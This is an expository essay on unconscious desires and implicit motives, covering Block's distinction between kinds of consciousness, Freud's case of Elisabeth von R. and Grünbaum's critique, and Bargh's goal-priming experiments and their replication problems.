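# Unconscious goals and implicit motives: the evidence for desire without awareness

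## What it means to want something without being aware of it

An unconscious desire is a want that influences what a person does, thinks or feels while the person is unaware of it. The idea is familiar from everyday life, as when someone tells a friend what the friend "really" wants, and Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, made it famous. Experimental psychologists now mostly use the terms "nonconscious goals" and "implicit motives", and philosophers argue over whether these states count as desires at all. Much of the argument depends on what "unaware" means, since the word covers several kinds of ignorance, including some that are common and unsurprising and others that may never occur.

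Take two fundraisers at the same charity, Ruth and Daniel. Their manager keeps a chart of monthly totals on the kitchen wall. On days when Daniel's bar is taller, Ruth works late, works her own figures into conversation and finds she has no time to help him with an application. When he loses a large donor she is in good spirits all afternoon. A friend asks whether she is trying to beat him. Ruth says no, she just likes to do the job properly, and she means it. Suppose the friend is right all the same. There are at least five things of which Ruth might be unaware:

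1. The cue that set her off. She may have walked past the chart without registering it.
2. The cue's influence on her. She may have read the chart with care and still have no idea that it is the reason she stayed late.
3. The goal itself. She does not know that beating Daniel is what she is after.
4. The cause of the goal, meaning where it came from in the first place. Perhaps she grew up with a brother whose school prizes stood on the mantelpiece.
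5. Any feeling of wanting. Either there is no such feeling, or there is one and she has not noticed it.

Being unaware of one of these tells us little about whether someone is aware of the others. A man who walks past a bakery may become hungry without noticing the smell of bread, yet be fully aware of his hunger. Ignorance of causes is nearly universal, since few people can say why they like the music they like. If Ruth were unaware only of the chart, or only of her brother's prizes, she could still readily say that she wants to win. Her denial is mistaken only if she is unaware of the goal, and even then she may or may not feel anything.

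Tanya Chartrand (2005), in *The Role of Conscious Awareness in Consumer Behavior*, asked researchers to be specific in much this way. She listed three things of which people may be unaware: the features of the environment that trigger an automatic process, the process itself, and its outcome. For questions about desire, "outcome" needs dividing further. The outcome of Ruth's glance at the chart might be an active goal, a late evening at her desk or a good mood, and she certainly knows that she is working late. (Lack of awareness is also only one of several features that psychologists group together as automaticity, and a process can have one without the rest.)

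### Goals, motives and desires

A goal is a represented outcome that guides and energises behaviour towards it. If the chart only made Ruth type faster, that effect would not be evidence of a goal. But if she fails with one donor and looks for another until her bar on the chart passes Daniel's, then something in her is tracking an outcome, and she is adjusting her behaviour to reach it.

Motives last longer than goals and are less specific. A motive is a standing preference for a class of incentives, such as achievement, power or affiliation with other people. Ruth might have had a strong achievement motive since she was a girl, and beating Daniel this month is one of many goals it has led to.

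Desire is the broadest of the three terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) groups together wanting water, craving gin and wishing never to have been born, and notes that philosophers dispute whether these are one kind of state or many. Desire differs from belief, roughly, in that a belief is true if it matches the world, whereas a desire is fulfilled when the world comes to match it. Someone can desire what she has no way of pursuing, such as that a committee decide in her favour whatever she does, so there can be desires without goals. Whether every goal is a desire depends on one's theory of desire. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, describes an account that characterises desire by how it works with belief to produce action, while other philosophers tie it to pleasure or to the appearance of something good.

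A prime is a cue that an experimenter presents incidentally to activate a concept or a goal, either below the threshold of conscious perception (subliminally) or in plain view (supraliminally). An implicit motive is a motive that researchers infer from the stories a person writes, rather than one the person reports in a questionnaire.

### Standing and occurrent desires

Most desires are inactive most of the time. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ben wants a new pair of skates for two or three months before he gets them, but for nearly all of that time the desire plays no role in his mind. Philosophers call a desire like this a standing desire, and call it occurrent when it is playing some role. A person can have an occurrent desire without acting on it, as when a man making breakfast thinks longingly of his bed.

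Standing desires show that a person can want something without being conscious of it. Ruth wants her daughter to pass her exams. In dreamless sleep Ruth is conscious of nothing, but she still has this desire, since it would be odd to say that she stopped wanting it when she fell asleep and will start again when she wakes.

This is a weak case, though, because the desire is inactive while she sleeps, and she will report it at once if someone wakes her and asks. By the same argument, she would have unconscious knowledge of the capital of France. No experiment was needed to establish that, and anyone who doubts that people act on unconscious desires can accept it.

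Some philosophers hold that only occurrent desires are real desires, and that a standing desire is just a disposition to generate them. One reply, given in the encyclopedia, is that standing desires help to explain what happens in a mind. For example, Nora notices a new tin of tea on her boyfriend's counter because she already had a standing desire to know what tea is available to her. One could answer that by the time she notices the tin, the desire is active and so no longer merely standing. This dispute need not be settled here, because on either view the sleeper has no desire that is moving her to do anything.

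The disputed case is an occurrent desire with no experience of wanting. The encyclopedia gives the example of a man who wants a new inkstand. His desire makes him move clumsily and smash the one he owns, but it never affects his thoughts or feelings. If this happened, his desire was occurrent when he moved clumsily. The example shows what an active desire outside awareness would be, but it gives no reason to think that anyone has ever broken an inkstand this way, and an observer could not distinguish this man from one who broke a shabby inkstand through mere clumsiness.

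The word "occurrent" also needs care, because some definitions of it rule out unconscious occurrent desire. Bartlett (2018), in *Occurrent states*, observes that many philosophers take occurrent states to be conscious states, which makes "unconscious occurrent desire" a contradiction and leaves nothing to investigate. Bartlett argues that this account is inadequate, as is the account on which occurrent states are the manifestations of dispositions, and proposes that occurrent states are active states. This definition is better for studying unconscious desire because it leaves open whether occurrent states are conscious.

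Some philosophers accept that "occurrent" and "conscious" differ in meaning but still hold that every occurrent desire is conscious. On their view, desiring has its own felt quality, as seeing red does, and a person who feels no desire has only an unexercised capacity for it. Anyone who thinks that desires consist of pleasures, or of things seeming good, has a reason to accept this view. If it is correct, Ruth either feels a wish to beat Daniel or has no active wish to beat him.

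According to the encyclopedia, Hulse, Read and Schroeder argued the other side in 2004. They argued that desires, roughly, present how things should be, while elements of consciousness present how things are, so a desire cannot be an element of consciousness. This may prove too much, because it implies that no desire is ever strictly part of experience, not even a craving someone openly admits, and Ruth's case is then no longer special. The argument also assumes that experience only presents how things are. A bad toothache seems to be a counterexample, because part of what it is like to have one is feeling that it should stop.

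### Two senses of "conscious"

So far "conscious" has meant two different things. The philosopher Ned Block (1995) distinguished them in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, and his terms have become standard.

A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. Block admits that he cannot define this without circularity and can only point to examples, such as seeing, hearing, smelling and having a pain. He includes desires among the states that can have this quality. A state is access-conscious if its content is available for report, reasoning and the rational control of action. This depends on what the state does in the larger system, not on what it is like to be in it. *Some Concepts of Consciousness*, a later version of Block's paper, tightened the requirement so that the mind must actually be broadcasting the content for use, not just holding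 it ready. This matters for standing desires. When Ruth is awake and thinking about lunch, she can call up her hopes for her daughter, so they meet the older definition, but they fail the newer one because nothing is broadcasting them.

According to Block, reports are the best practical guide to whether a person has access to a mental state, but the ability to report a state is the least important part of the concept of access. Someone who could not put a desire into words might still reason from it when she plans her week.

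Block's examples show how each kind of consciousness might occur without the other. In the first, someone deep in conversation realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been digging up the street for some time. On Block's reading, she had been hearing it all along but could use the information only at noon, so until then she had phenomenal consciousness without access. The reverse case is an invented patient, based on blindsight. People with blindsight, who have damage to the primary visual cortex, say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet they guess well above chance whether, say, an X or an O is there. Block imagines one who learns to prompt himself to guess, and so comes to know that there is an X without any visual experience of it. This patient would have access without phenomenal consciousness. No actual patient seems to be like this, and real blindsight lacks both kinds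 of consciousness.

Given this distinction, Ruth could want to win unconsciously in three different ways. She might feel the wish all day, as the talker hears the drill, but be unable to report it or reason from it. She might know that she wants to win but feel nothing. Or she might neither feel the wish nor have access to it, even though it keeps her at her desk until nine. Her sincere denial is evidence against the second possibility, but it doesn't help us decide between the other two.

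Block argues that a Freudian wish is unconscious because it comes out in slips and dreams but is not freely available for reasoning, action and report. Freud's theory does not require the wish to be unfelt, so it might still be phenomenally conscious. A clinician could therefore be right about every repressed wish she has diagnosed without having found a desire that is not experienced.

Simply asking people about their goals has a further complication. Winkielman and Schooler (2011), in *Splitting consciousness*, distinguish mental contents that are unconscious, those that a person experiences without reflecting on them, and those that she explicitly recognises as her own current state, which they call meta-conscious. A hungry infant presumably feels hunger without thinking "I am hungry", and an adult's mind can wander for half a page before she notices that she has stopped reading. A question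 such as "Did you pursue this goal?" tests only for explicit recognition. Ruth can answer no because there was nothing to feel, or because she felt something and did not reflect on it. She may also have noticed that she was keyed up and wrongly put it down to conscientiousness. Winkielman and Schooler call this kind of error a translation dissociation, and think it especially likely when people put ambiguous or nonverbal experiences into words.

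Being asked about their state of mind is one of the things that prompts people to examine it. Even if Ruth says yes on Friday, the question may have made her aware of a desire she was not aware of on Tuesday.

### Reading an effect size

Much of the evidence about unconscious goals consists of differences between groups, which psychologists usually express as an effect size called d. It is the difference between two group means divided by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the mean. Suppose an experimenter gives 50 people a puzzle containing words such as "win" and "strive", gives another 50 a puzzle with neutral words, and then counts how many anagrams each person solves. The people who saw the striving words solve 11 on average and the others 10, and the standard deviation within each group is 2. Then

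d = (11 − 10) / 2 = 0.5.

If the scores follow a bell curve and d is 0.5, a randomly chosen person from the striving group will outscore a randomly chosen person from the neutral group about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect. With a d of 0.2, the figure is about 56 per cent. These advantages are modest, and a single experiment measures them imprecisely. With 50 people in each group, the 95 per cent confidence interval around a d of 0.5 runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.9, and with 20 in each group it includes zero.

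The effect size d also does not measure awareness. A large value would show that the words changed how many anagrams people solved, but those people might have guessed the experimenter's purpose or known that they were trying hard. Showing that they were unaware of a goal requires separate evidence, and showing that they felt nothing requires further evidence.

### The two questions

The first question is whether it is established that people have unconscious occurrent desires, meaning wants that are motivating them now but that they do not experience at all. Cases of people who are asleep, or who have merely failed to notice a cue, do not answer it.

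The other question is whether unconscious desires, if people have them, would support saying that an AI system wants things. They may not, because "unconscious" can mean something different in each case. As Block notes, people call a Freudian wish unconscious because the person lacks access to it, but they call an unfeeling robot or computer unconscious because it lacks experience. If a person felt a desire all along and merely didn't report it, that desire would be no precedent for one in a system that feels nothing.

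## Clinical inference and the change from repressed wishes to automatic goals

Freud inferred unconscious wishes from behaviour and experiences that people could not explain, such as forgetting familiar words, having dreams that made no sense to them and suffering pains for which doctors could find no injury. In his 1915 paper "The Unconscious", which Akhtar and O'Neil's *On Freud's The Unconscious* (2018) reproduces in translation, he argues that such events look disconnected if we consider only conscious mental acts, but start to make sense if we suppose that unconscious ones link them. As LacanOnline's *Reading ‘The Unconscious’* (2010) explains, he also compares this inference with the one we make about other people, whose minds we cannot observe but infer from their behaviour. Freud thinks we should treat our own puzzling acts as if they were somebody else's.

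This doesn't show that wishes fill the gaps. An editor's note to the paper points out that purely physical events in the brain could also fill them, and that Freud spent months in 1895 trying to build a psychology from such events before he gave up.

Freud had a better example from hypnosis. A doctor leaves his umbrella in the corner of a hospital ward, hypnotises a patient and tells him that when the doctor comes back, he is to hold the umbrella open over the doctor's head. When the doctor returns, the patient, now awake, obeys. Asked why, he is embarrassed and says he thought the doctor would want it open before going out into the rain. In *A note on the unconscious in psycho-analysis*, Freud (1912) reasoned that in such cases the doctor's order is "active and unconscious at the same time", and that hysterical symptoms come from ideas in the same condition.

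The umbrella case is fairly good evidence because the onlookers heard the order, so they know the cause without relying on what the patient says. A sceptic may still suspect that he remembers the order and is playing along. In ordinary treatment, the analyst has no such independent knowledge and must reconstruct the wish. The example is awkward for Freud because it shows how easily a doctor can put an idea into a patient's head.

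### Elisabeth von R.

One of the clearest reconstructions is in *Studies on Hysteria*, which Freud published with Josef Breuer in 1895. In the autumn of 1892, a colleague referred a twenty-four-year-old woman to Freud, who called her Elisabeth von R. Her legs had hurt for more than two years and she had trouble walking. Freud noticed that when he pinched the painful skin on her thighs, her face showed something more like pleasure than pain, and he began to suspect that the pains had to do with her thoughts.

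Freud asked Elisabeth when her pains had come on. She remembered a long walk with her sister's husband at a summer resort, and then an hour alone on a hillside, wishing she could be as happy as her sister. The pains were bad after both. Her sister later died. During one session Elisabeth heard her brother-in-law's voice in the next room and asked to stop, and Freud saw that her pains had suddenly returned. When he pressed her about the day of her sister's death, she recalled thinking at the bedside that her brother-in-law was free now and she could be his wife.

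Freud concluded that his patient loved her brother-in-law, that her conscience would not allow it, and that she had driven the wish out of her mind and developed the pains instead. When he told her this, she cried out that it wasn't true, that he had talked her into it, and that she could never be so wicked. Her pains got worse, then improved over the following months. In the spring of 1894 Freud obtained an invitation to a private ball, where he watched her dance.

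Freud called driving out such a wish "repression". In the 1915 paper he says that repression does not destroy an idea but prevents it from becoming conscious. An idea starts out unconscious and has to pass a kind of censorship. If it passes, it becomes conscious, or the person can call it to mind at will, as Ruth can with her hopes for her daughter. If it fails, the mind withholds the energy that would make it conscious, but the idea keeps an unconscious charge of its own, so a steady counterforce has to hold it down. In *The Origin and Development of Psychoanalysis*, Freud (1910) compared this to throwing a noisy man out of a lecture, after which some of the audience must put their chairs against the door because he will try to get back in. The motto of Freud's *The Interpretation of Dreams* (1900) is a line from Virgil about stirring up the underworld. He explained in a letter of 1927 that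 it referred to the rejected wish, which stirs up the unconscious "in order to get a hearing".

These metaphors imply that a repressed wish differs from a merely forgotten one in two ways. It is out of awareness because the person finds it unacceptable, and it continues to have effects as long as it remains out of awareness.

### The problem of suggestion

Elisabeth's protest that Freud had talked her into it became the main philosophical objection to his method. Adolf Grünbaum developed this objection in *The Foundations of Psychoanalysis* (1984). Patients learn what their analysts expect from what the analysts tell them and from small signs of interest, and they may then produce memories and associations to match. If they do, reports that agree with the theory are poor evidence for it.

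Freud knew of this objection. He answered that a false interpretation would not cure anyone, because a patient overcomes her conflicts only if what the analyst tells her tallies with something real in her. Grünbaum called this the Tally Argument. It goes roughly like this:

1. Only psychoanalysis gives patients correct insight into the unconscious causes of a neurosis.
2. Without that insight, no neurosis goes away for good.
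3. So when psychoanalysis cures a patient for good, its account of her unconscious is correct.

The second premise is false if neuroses sometimes clear up by themselves or yield to treatments that offer no such insight. Both seem to happen, and Grünbaum notes that Freud eventually admitted that neuroses can clear up spontaneously. Freud's 1915 paper also relies on success in treatment, which it counts as "incontrovertible proof" of the unconscious.

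Elisabeth might have improved because someone listened to her for months, or because time had passed since the deaths in her family. According to the encyclopedia entry *Elisabeth von R., Case of*, her daughter recalled her saying that Freud had tried to persuade her she was in love with her brother-in-law, "but that wasn't really so". The daughter also said that Freud had the family history substantially right. This testimony is second-hand, and a Freudian can reply that a patient would be expected to deny a repressed wish. But if her denial fits the theory as well as her agreement would have, her agreement would have been very weak evidence for the theory.

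Grünbaum had another objection, which would stand even if analysts never influenced anyone. If a patient's associations lead from a symptom to a wish, that shows the two are connected in her mind, but not that the wish caused the symptom. Lippman (2019), in *The Aliquis Lapse Preparing the Ground with Minna*, retells Freud's example of a travelling companion who could not recall the Latin word *aliquis*, "someone", in a line of Virgil. Freud traced the lapse to the man's worry that his lover was pregnant. But a man with that worry might arrive at it from almost any word. The philologist Sebastiano Timpanaro argued in *The Freudian Slip* (1976) that other words in the line would have led to it just as well, and that *aliquis* is easy to leave out because the sentence makes sense without it. The man was also largely aware of the worry, since he needed little prompting to bring it up, so at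 most he was unaware of its influence on his memory.

Hans Eysenck made a similar complaint about Freud's leading example, a dream about a patient called Irma. LacanOnline's *What's so Unconscious about the Unconscious?* reports that he asked what was unconscious about the wish Freud found in it, which was to be absolved of medical malpractice.

Drew Westen replied in *The Scientific Legacy of Sigmund Freud* (1998) that psychodynamic psychology no longer depends on what patients say to analysts. He gave up much of Freud but defended a few broad claims, including that people have unconscious motives and can have conflicting feelings about the same person. He cited evidence from outside the consulting room, including David McClelland's research on motives inferred from stories and a 1993 study by Jonathan Shedler, Martin Mayman and Melvin Manis. The study compared people's questionnaire answers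 about their mental health with a clinician's judgement of their early memories. People who called themselves healthy, but whose memories the clinician judged to be troubled, showed larger heart and blood-pressure reactions to stressful tasks than people who were healthy by both measures.

Suggestion cannot easily explain that result, because nobody had spent months persuading these people of anything and blood pressure is hard to fake. So Westen is right that some psychodynamic claims have independent support. But those claims are much more general than Freud's claim about Elisabeth. A man may be more distressed than he admits without having any repressed wish, and blood pressure readings could not reveal a specific wish, such as Elisabeth's supposed wish to marry her brother-in-law.

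### Ignorance without shame

By the time Grünbaum wrote, experimental psychologists had found that people are often wrong about themselves even when they have nothing to hide. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, described an experiment in a shop, where they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair over the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons. When the researchers asked directly whether position could have mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

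In another of their experiments, 81 male students memorised pairs of words. Some pairs were meant to make particular answers more likely in a later task. "Ocean" and "moon", for example, were meant to prompt the answer "Tide" when the students were asked to name a detergent. Such pairs raised the frequency of the intended answers from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave the pairs as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

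These students behaved much like the man with the umbrella, who also gave a plausible reason that was not the real one. Nisbett and Wilson explain this without repression, proposing that people seldom observe the causes of their own choices and, when asked, look for a cause that seems likely to produce such a choice. Someone choosing stockings would cite quality rather than position, because position isn't a plausible reason to prefer a pair. On this account, people identify the true cause correctly when it is an obvious one.

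The stockings study has weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge. The shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They may also have been partly right. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people looked from left to right and waited until the end to choose. If so, a shopper may really have judged the last pair to be the best without knowing that its position had influenced her. In any case, she knew she was looking for the best pair, so in the terms used for Ruth's case, she was aware of her goal but unaware of a cue's influence.

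Some older experiments that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed bear more directly on motives. In one, Zimbardo and colleagues asked people to sit through a second series of electric shocks, giving some of them good reasons to do so and others hardly any. Those given hardly any reason showed weaker skin responses to the shocks and learned better during them, as if they had persuaded themselves that the shocks weren't so bad. Yet they did not report significantly less pain. In most of the studies in the review, people's behaviour or physiology changed but their reports of their feelings and motives did not. Their motives may have changed without their noticing. It is also possible that the rating scales were too crude to pick up a change that people did feel, or that something other than the supposed motive affected their behaviour.

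John Kihlstrom gave this field a name in "The Cognitive Unconscious" (1987). He brought together research on skills, subliminal perception, memory and hypnosis, and argued that much mental processing routinely happens outside consciousness. Skills were important to his case because people attend closely to the steps at first and stop doing so with practice. A typist who once hunted for each letter now thinks of the word and may be unable to say which finger types the "c".

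The typist's skill is automatic, but she still decides to write the letter. John Bargh argued that goals can become automatic too. In his account, when someone repeatedly pursues the same goal in the same situation, the two become linked in memory, until the situation alone can activate the goal without her deciding to pursue it. Custers and Aarts (2010), in *The Unconscious Will*, add that people may pick up such links from social norms, people who matter to them and the media.

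### The two conceptions compared

Suppose again that Ruth is trying to beat Daniel and doesn't know it. A Freudian might say that she can't bear to think of herself as envious, because she was once envious of her brother and ashamed of it. On Bargh's account, she has competed so often, at school and in earlier jobs, that seeing a chart of results now makes her compete before she has thought about it. Lumer (2019), in *Unconscious Motives and Actions*, describes this as the difference between a motivated unconscious and a "new unconscious" that keeps things out of consciousness merely for efficiency. Wilson and Elizabeth Dunn, in their 2004 review *Self-Knowledge*, similarly distinguish motivated from non-motivated limits on what people know about themselves.

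The two accounts should predict different things. If Ruth is repressing the goal, it should be harder for her to recognise the more it shames her. If the goal has become automatic, the difficulty should depend on how often she has pursued it in places like this one. A goal that is both shameful and well practised, as rivalry often is, will not help us choose between the accounts.

They also differ on what it would take for Ruth to find out. In the 1915 paper, Freud argues that telling a patient about her wish is not enough, because she must first overcome the resistance that made her reject it. An automatic goal meets no such resistance. Custers and Aarts allow that people may become conscious of their motivation afterwards, when someone asks them to reflect on it, though the steps that activated the goal may stay as hidden as the typist's finger movements. So Ruth's friend might expect a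 shrug and "I suppose I am" if the goal is automatic, and an indignant denial if the wish is repressed. But an indignant denial would not show that Ruth has a repressed wish, because people also react that way to false claims about themselves.

Freud expected the unconscious to contain mainly sexual and aggressive wishes that follow rules quite unlike those of conscious thought. For Custers and Aarts, it contains representations of outcomes, such as making money or performing well, that people have learned to associate with reward. These could include any goal, even a respectable one.

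Neither conception says that the person feels the desire while it is unconscious. In the 1915 paper, Freud held that repressed ideas continue to exist as actual structures in the unconscious, while a repressed feeling is only a "potential beginning" that never develops. On this view, Elisabeth would not have felt her wish while she repressed it. But Freud could not check this, and his evidence fits equally well with a love that she felt and refused to think about.

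Custers and Aarts call Freud's theory largely unfalsifiable, a charge that Karl Popper had made famous. Grünbaum, though also a critic of Freud, disagreed. For example, Freud traced paranoia to repressed homosexual wishes. If he was right, paranoia should become rarer where the taboo on homosexuality weakens, and that prediction could turn out to be false. Claims about individual patients are harder to test, because an analyst can read love, indifference and disgust alike as signs of the same wish.

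A particular claim about automatic goals is easier to refute than one about a repressed wish. If a researcher gives the cue to one group but not another and both behave alike, the cue had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson report that most of the stimuli they expected to matter made no difference, and they found the effect of position only because they were trying, without success, to influence shoppers with the smell of the clothes. The general theory is harder to refute, though, since a psychologist can always explain a failure by saying that the cue was too weak or that these participants never had the goal.

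Some psychologists have tried to bring the two traditions back together. In *The Unconscious* (2020), Joel Weinberger and Valentina Stoycheva treat unconscious processes as a normal part of how minds work, and use research on implicit memory, automaticity and motivation to rethink what clinicians see in their patients. On this approach, a therapist can take unconscious motives seriously without assuming that they are all repressed wishes. Repression might itself be a habit. Someone who has turned away from a painful thought often enough may come to do so without deciding to. This is a reasonable guess about how Elisabeth could have kept a wish from herself, but it is not evidence that she had one.

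## Experiments that prime goals with visible cues

If a situation can activate a goal without any decision, an experimenter should be able to activate the goal by creating the situation. In 1990 John Bargh proposed his auto-motive model, an account of automatic goals. In Ruth's case, she might first decide to come top when she is eleven and sees her marks pinned up beside everyone else's. She makes the same decision nearly every time a teacher posts results, until posted results alone activate the goal. Years later the chart in the charity's kitchen activates it, and the goal then directs her attention and behaviour as it would if she had chosen it that morning.

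According to Seitchik and Harkins (2014), a goal becomes automatic in this way when a situation activates it often and consistently. So if Ruth had competed over some lists of results and ignored others, the link should be weaker.

An automatic goal differs from a habit, which is a fixed response to a stimulus. Custers and Aarts give the example of smashing a beeping alarm clock. If Ruth only had a habit of phoning donors whenever she saw a chart, she would phone them even on a day when nobody was answering. A goal would lead her to try writing letters instead.

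The model implies only that Ruth didn't have to decide to want to win. She might still admit that she wants to if asked. In later experiments, Bargh tried to support a stronger claim, that a goal can keep guiding people while they are unaware of it.

Such a link could take years to form, so experimenters usually rely on an existing one. They assume that most students have a goal of doing well, and they try to activate it with words.

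### The puzzles and the fishing game

Bargh, Lee-Chai and colleagues (2001) reported five experiments in *The Automated Will*. In the first, 78 students worked on language puzzles they believed were unconnected. Psychologists call this cover story an "unrelated studies" set-up, and they use it to keep people from wondering whether one task is supposed to affect the next.

Students first searched a grid of letters for hidden words. For some, these included "win", "compete", "succeed", "strive", "attain", "achieve" and "master". The others looked for words such as "ranch", "carpet" and "shampoo". Everyone then did three more puzzles, each containing ten hidden words, with only a theme (bugs, colours or food) as a guide. The students who had searched for achievement words found significantly more of these thirty words.

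These students saw the primes, because their task was to find them. If they were unaware of anything, it was how the words affected them afterwards.

In *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects*, Harris, Coburn and colleagues (2013) point out a weakness of this experiment that is unrelated to awareness: it used only one letter grid for the achievement words and one for the neutral words. If the achievement grid happened to be easier, the students who solved it may have started the later puzzles in better spirits. Harris and colleagues made five grids for each condition to avoid this problem, and their attempts to reproduce the effect failed.

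In the second experiment, students played a game in which they fished a shared lake and chose how much of their catch to put back. Some had first read words to do with cooperating, and they put back more than those who had not. Bargh and colleagues also told some students outright to cooperate, which had a similar effect. They later asked the students how much they had tried to cooperate. The answers matched behaviour among those who had been told to cooperate, but not among those who had only read the words.

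The third experiment tested whether the words merely changed how students saw the task. Someone who has just read "compete" may see an ordinary puzzle as a contest and respond accordingly. So after the priming puzzle, some students did more puzzles, while others read about a person and judged how much he cared about achievement. In each group, some students started immediately and others after a five-minute delay. With no delay, the achievement words affected both the puzzle scores and the judgements. After five minutes, the effect on the judgements had gone, but the effect on the puzzle scores had grown.

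In the fourth experiment, students made words out of letter tiles while the experimenter was out of the room. A voice on an intercom told them to stop, and a hidden camera recorded whether they did. In the achievement group, 57 per cent kept working after the signal, compared with 22 per cent of the others. In the fifth, the experimenter interrupted a word task and let students choose between going back to it and rating cartoons, which was more enjoyable. Of those who had seen achievement words, 66 per cent went back, compared with 32 per cent of the rest.

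### Why these results looked like goals

Reading a word can affect people without making them want anything. For example, Harris and colleagues note that people recognise "nurse" more quickly after reading "doctor". One common explanation is that activation spreads from one concept to related ones in memory. A critic of Bargh could therefore say that "achieve" and "strive" had only activated some concepts.

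The last three experiments were Bargh's answer. An active concept usually fades, so little of it should remain after five minutes of doing something else. Motivation often grows when it isn't satisfied. Someone who wants a cigarette and can't have one usually wants it more after an hour. If the words had activated a goal, five minutes without a chance to pursue it might strengthen it, and the puzzle scores fit this. The judgements of the stranger came from the same primes and the same delay, so they show roughly what happened to the concept while the effect on performance was growing.

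Persistence and resumption are signs of a goal because a goal can be satisfied. Until it is, the person has a reason to continue, and to go back if she is interrupted. The psychologist Kurt Lewin thought an unfinished task leaves a tension that only finishing it can discharge. A concept can't be satisfied in this way. Activating one might make someone faster at spotting words, but it doesn't explain why she would ignore a voice telling her to stop, or turn down the cartoons.

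The students in the achievement group may also have persisted because the task was going well. People enjoy what they are good at, and the first experiment suggests that this group was probably doing better at its task. Growth over a delay is harder to explain this way, since nobody was succeeding at anything relevant during the five minutes. The third experiment is therefore the strongest evidence of the five for a goal, though one such result is weak support for a theory.

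Gollwitzer and Bargh, in *Automaticity in Goal Pursuit*, later went further, claiming that unconscious goals are especially effective at keeping a person "on task". Whether or not this is true, persistence does not show that a goal is unconscious. Bargh and colleagues looked for persistence and resumption because these were already familiar features of conscious goals. So the more strongly these experiments show that the students had a goal, the more the students behaved like people who had simply decided to do well.

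### Asking people afterwards

The evidence that the students were unaware therefore comes mostly from what they said at the end. Psychologists use a procedure called funnelled debriefing, which starts with broad questions and gradually becomes more specific, because a specific question can give away the answer. Harris and colleagues first checked whether participants had understood the instructions. They then asked what participants thought the experiment was about, and whether one task might have affected another. Finally, they asked participants to guess how the first puzzle could have been related to the later ones.

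Harris and colleagues excluded from their analysis three of their 106 participants, who had worked out that the achievement words were related to performance on the later puzzles. Custers and Aarts report that extensive debriefing in Bargh's experiments showed that the students perceived no influence of the first task on the second.

This procedure can miss awareness. A student may think "right, let's do this properly" as she circles "succeed", then forget the thought before anyone asks. Or she may have suspicions but keep them to herself because she doesn't want to spoil the experiment or look foolish if she is wrong. The procedure can also produce false positives, because the last question asks people to guess, and someone who hadn't suspected a connection until then may guess correctly.

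A more serious problem is that the questions ask whether the student noticed that the words influenced her, whereas Bargh claims that she had a goal she was unaware of. The first section listed these as separate things Ruth might not know. A student who knew she had been trying as hard as she could could still truthfully say that the first puzzle had no effect on her.

Psychologists do not all mean the same thing by awareness. *Smelly primes*, an article on priming with odours, notes that for cognitive psychologists, being unaware of a stimulus means being unable to perceive it, while social psychologists are often content if people perceive the stimulus but don't realise how it influences them. Bargh's students were unaware by the second standard. Lumer, who uses "unconscious priming" in much the same way, treats achievement priming as a standard example of something unnoticed influencing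 a conscious decision. Lumer's description seems right for the word puzzles, because the experimenter had told both groups to find as many words as possible, so all the students knew about that goal.

Bargh could reply that all the students knew they were looking for names of insects, but those who had read "compete" and "win" also had an unconscious goal to achieve. This is possible, and would make the experiment much more interesting. But a student who wanted to find the words a little more than her neighbour did would have scored the same, and the debriefing questions do not distinguish her from a student with a second, unconscious goal.

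The fishing game provides better evidence because students were asked about trying to cooperate. The mismatch between what the primed students said and what they did suggests that they had limited insight into their own cooperativeness. But they may have known that they wanted to be fair and been poor at rating how much. A student who has never seen anyone else play has little idea whether returning half her fish counts as trying hard. Students told to cooperate could at least compare their behavior with the experimenter's instruction.

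None of these questions was about feelings, so a student who felt keen and competitive throughout the ten minutes could give the same answers as one who felt nothing.

### How a goal could start without a decision

Even psychologists who accepted the results had trouble explaining them. Most theories of motivation say that before pursuing an outcome, a person brings it to mind, considers whether she has the means to reach it, and judges whether it is worth having. The last two sound like things one does consciously. In their article in *Science* in 2010, Custers and Aarts proposed a mechanism that would do both without consciousness:

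1. A cue activates the representation of a goal, such as doing well.
2. The representation prepares actions that have led to that outcome in the past.
3. It also activates a positive feeling that the person has come to associate with the outcome, and this acts as a reward signal.
4. If both happen, the person pursues the goal, puts effort into it, and adjusts what she does when something gets in the way.

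The second step relies on William James's idea that thinking of an action tends to cause it. Someone who wants coffee thinks of picking up the cup, and her arm reaches for it without her knowing which muscles to contract. Custers and Aarts think that larger actions can work similarly, as when someone drives to the office while thinking about something else.

Preparation alone would make people act on every idea that crossed their minds. The reward signal makes some outcomes worth effort, and it comes from a person's history. If Ruth was happy when she came top, the thought of coming top now brings back some of that happiness, and on this account the association can motivate her before she has judged anything. A goal that never made her happy would lack the signal, so the same cue should not motivate her.

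"Feeling" may be a misleading word for the third step. Custers and Aarts describe a signal that affects how much effort someone makes, and they say it can operate outside awareness. But they do not show that it is unfelt. Someone might feel slight pleasure at the word "win" and pay no attention to it.

Custers, Aarts and Hans Marien tested the mechanism with a handgrip. Young adults had to squeeze it when a start sign appeared. Beforehand, the researchers flashed words about physical exertion to some of them, too briefly to perceive, and showed some of them clearly visible positive words such as "good" and "nice". The researchers could then compare people who had received exertion words alone, positive words alone, both or neither.

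Those who had received exertion words began to squeeze earlier, but only those who received them paired with positive words also squeezed harder and for longer. The mechanism predicts this, since the idea of exertion should prepare the action and the positive words should motivate it. A good mood alone can't explain the result, because positive words without exertion words did not have the same effect. How motivated people said they were was unrelated to the exertion words.

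Participants' reports do not always follow this pattern. In a 2005 experiment, the same two psychologists paired hidden words for an activity, such as solving puzzles, with visible positive words. Participants worked harder to get to the activity, but they also said they wanted to do it more. They were aware of the desire, though they may not have known its cause. An experiment like this can support the mechanism without supporting the claim that the resulting desire is unconscious.

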